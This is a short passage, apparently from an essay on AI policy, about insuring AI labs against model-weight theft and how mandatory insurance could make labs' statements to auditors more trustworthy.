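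A fixed payment would also reward a lab for noticing a theft, which ordinary cover hardly does. But proving the theft would be a serious problem. Both sides can measure a model's accuracy, whereas the thief may be the only person who is sure that a copy exists. The insurer would save $500 million whenever the evidence was judged insufficient, so the lab would probably want a third party to judge it.

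Requiring labs to carry insurance would also make the penalty for false statements more serious. A lab with $100 billion in cash may not care much if an insurer cancels its policy and returns the premium. But if the law barred the lab from training or running its largest models without insurance, cancellation could stop its business. Lawmakers would probably still want victims to be paid, so the insurer might have to pay them first and then recover the money from the lab. Even so, the lab's managers would have a much stronger reason to make sure what they told the auditor was true.
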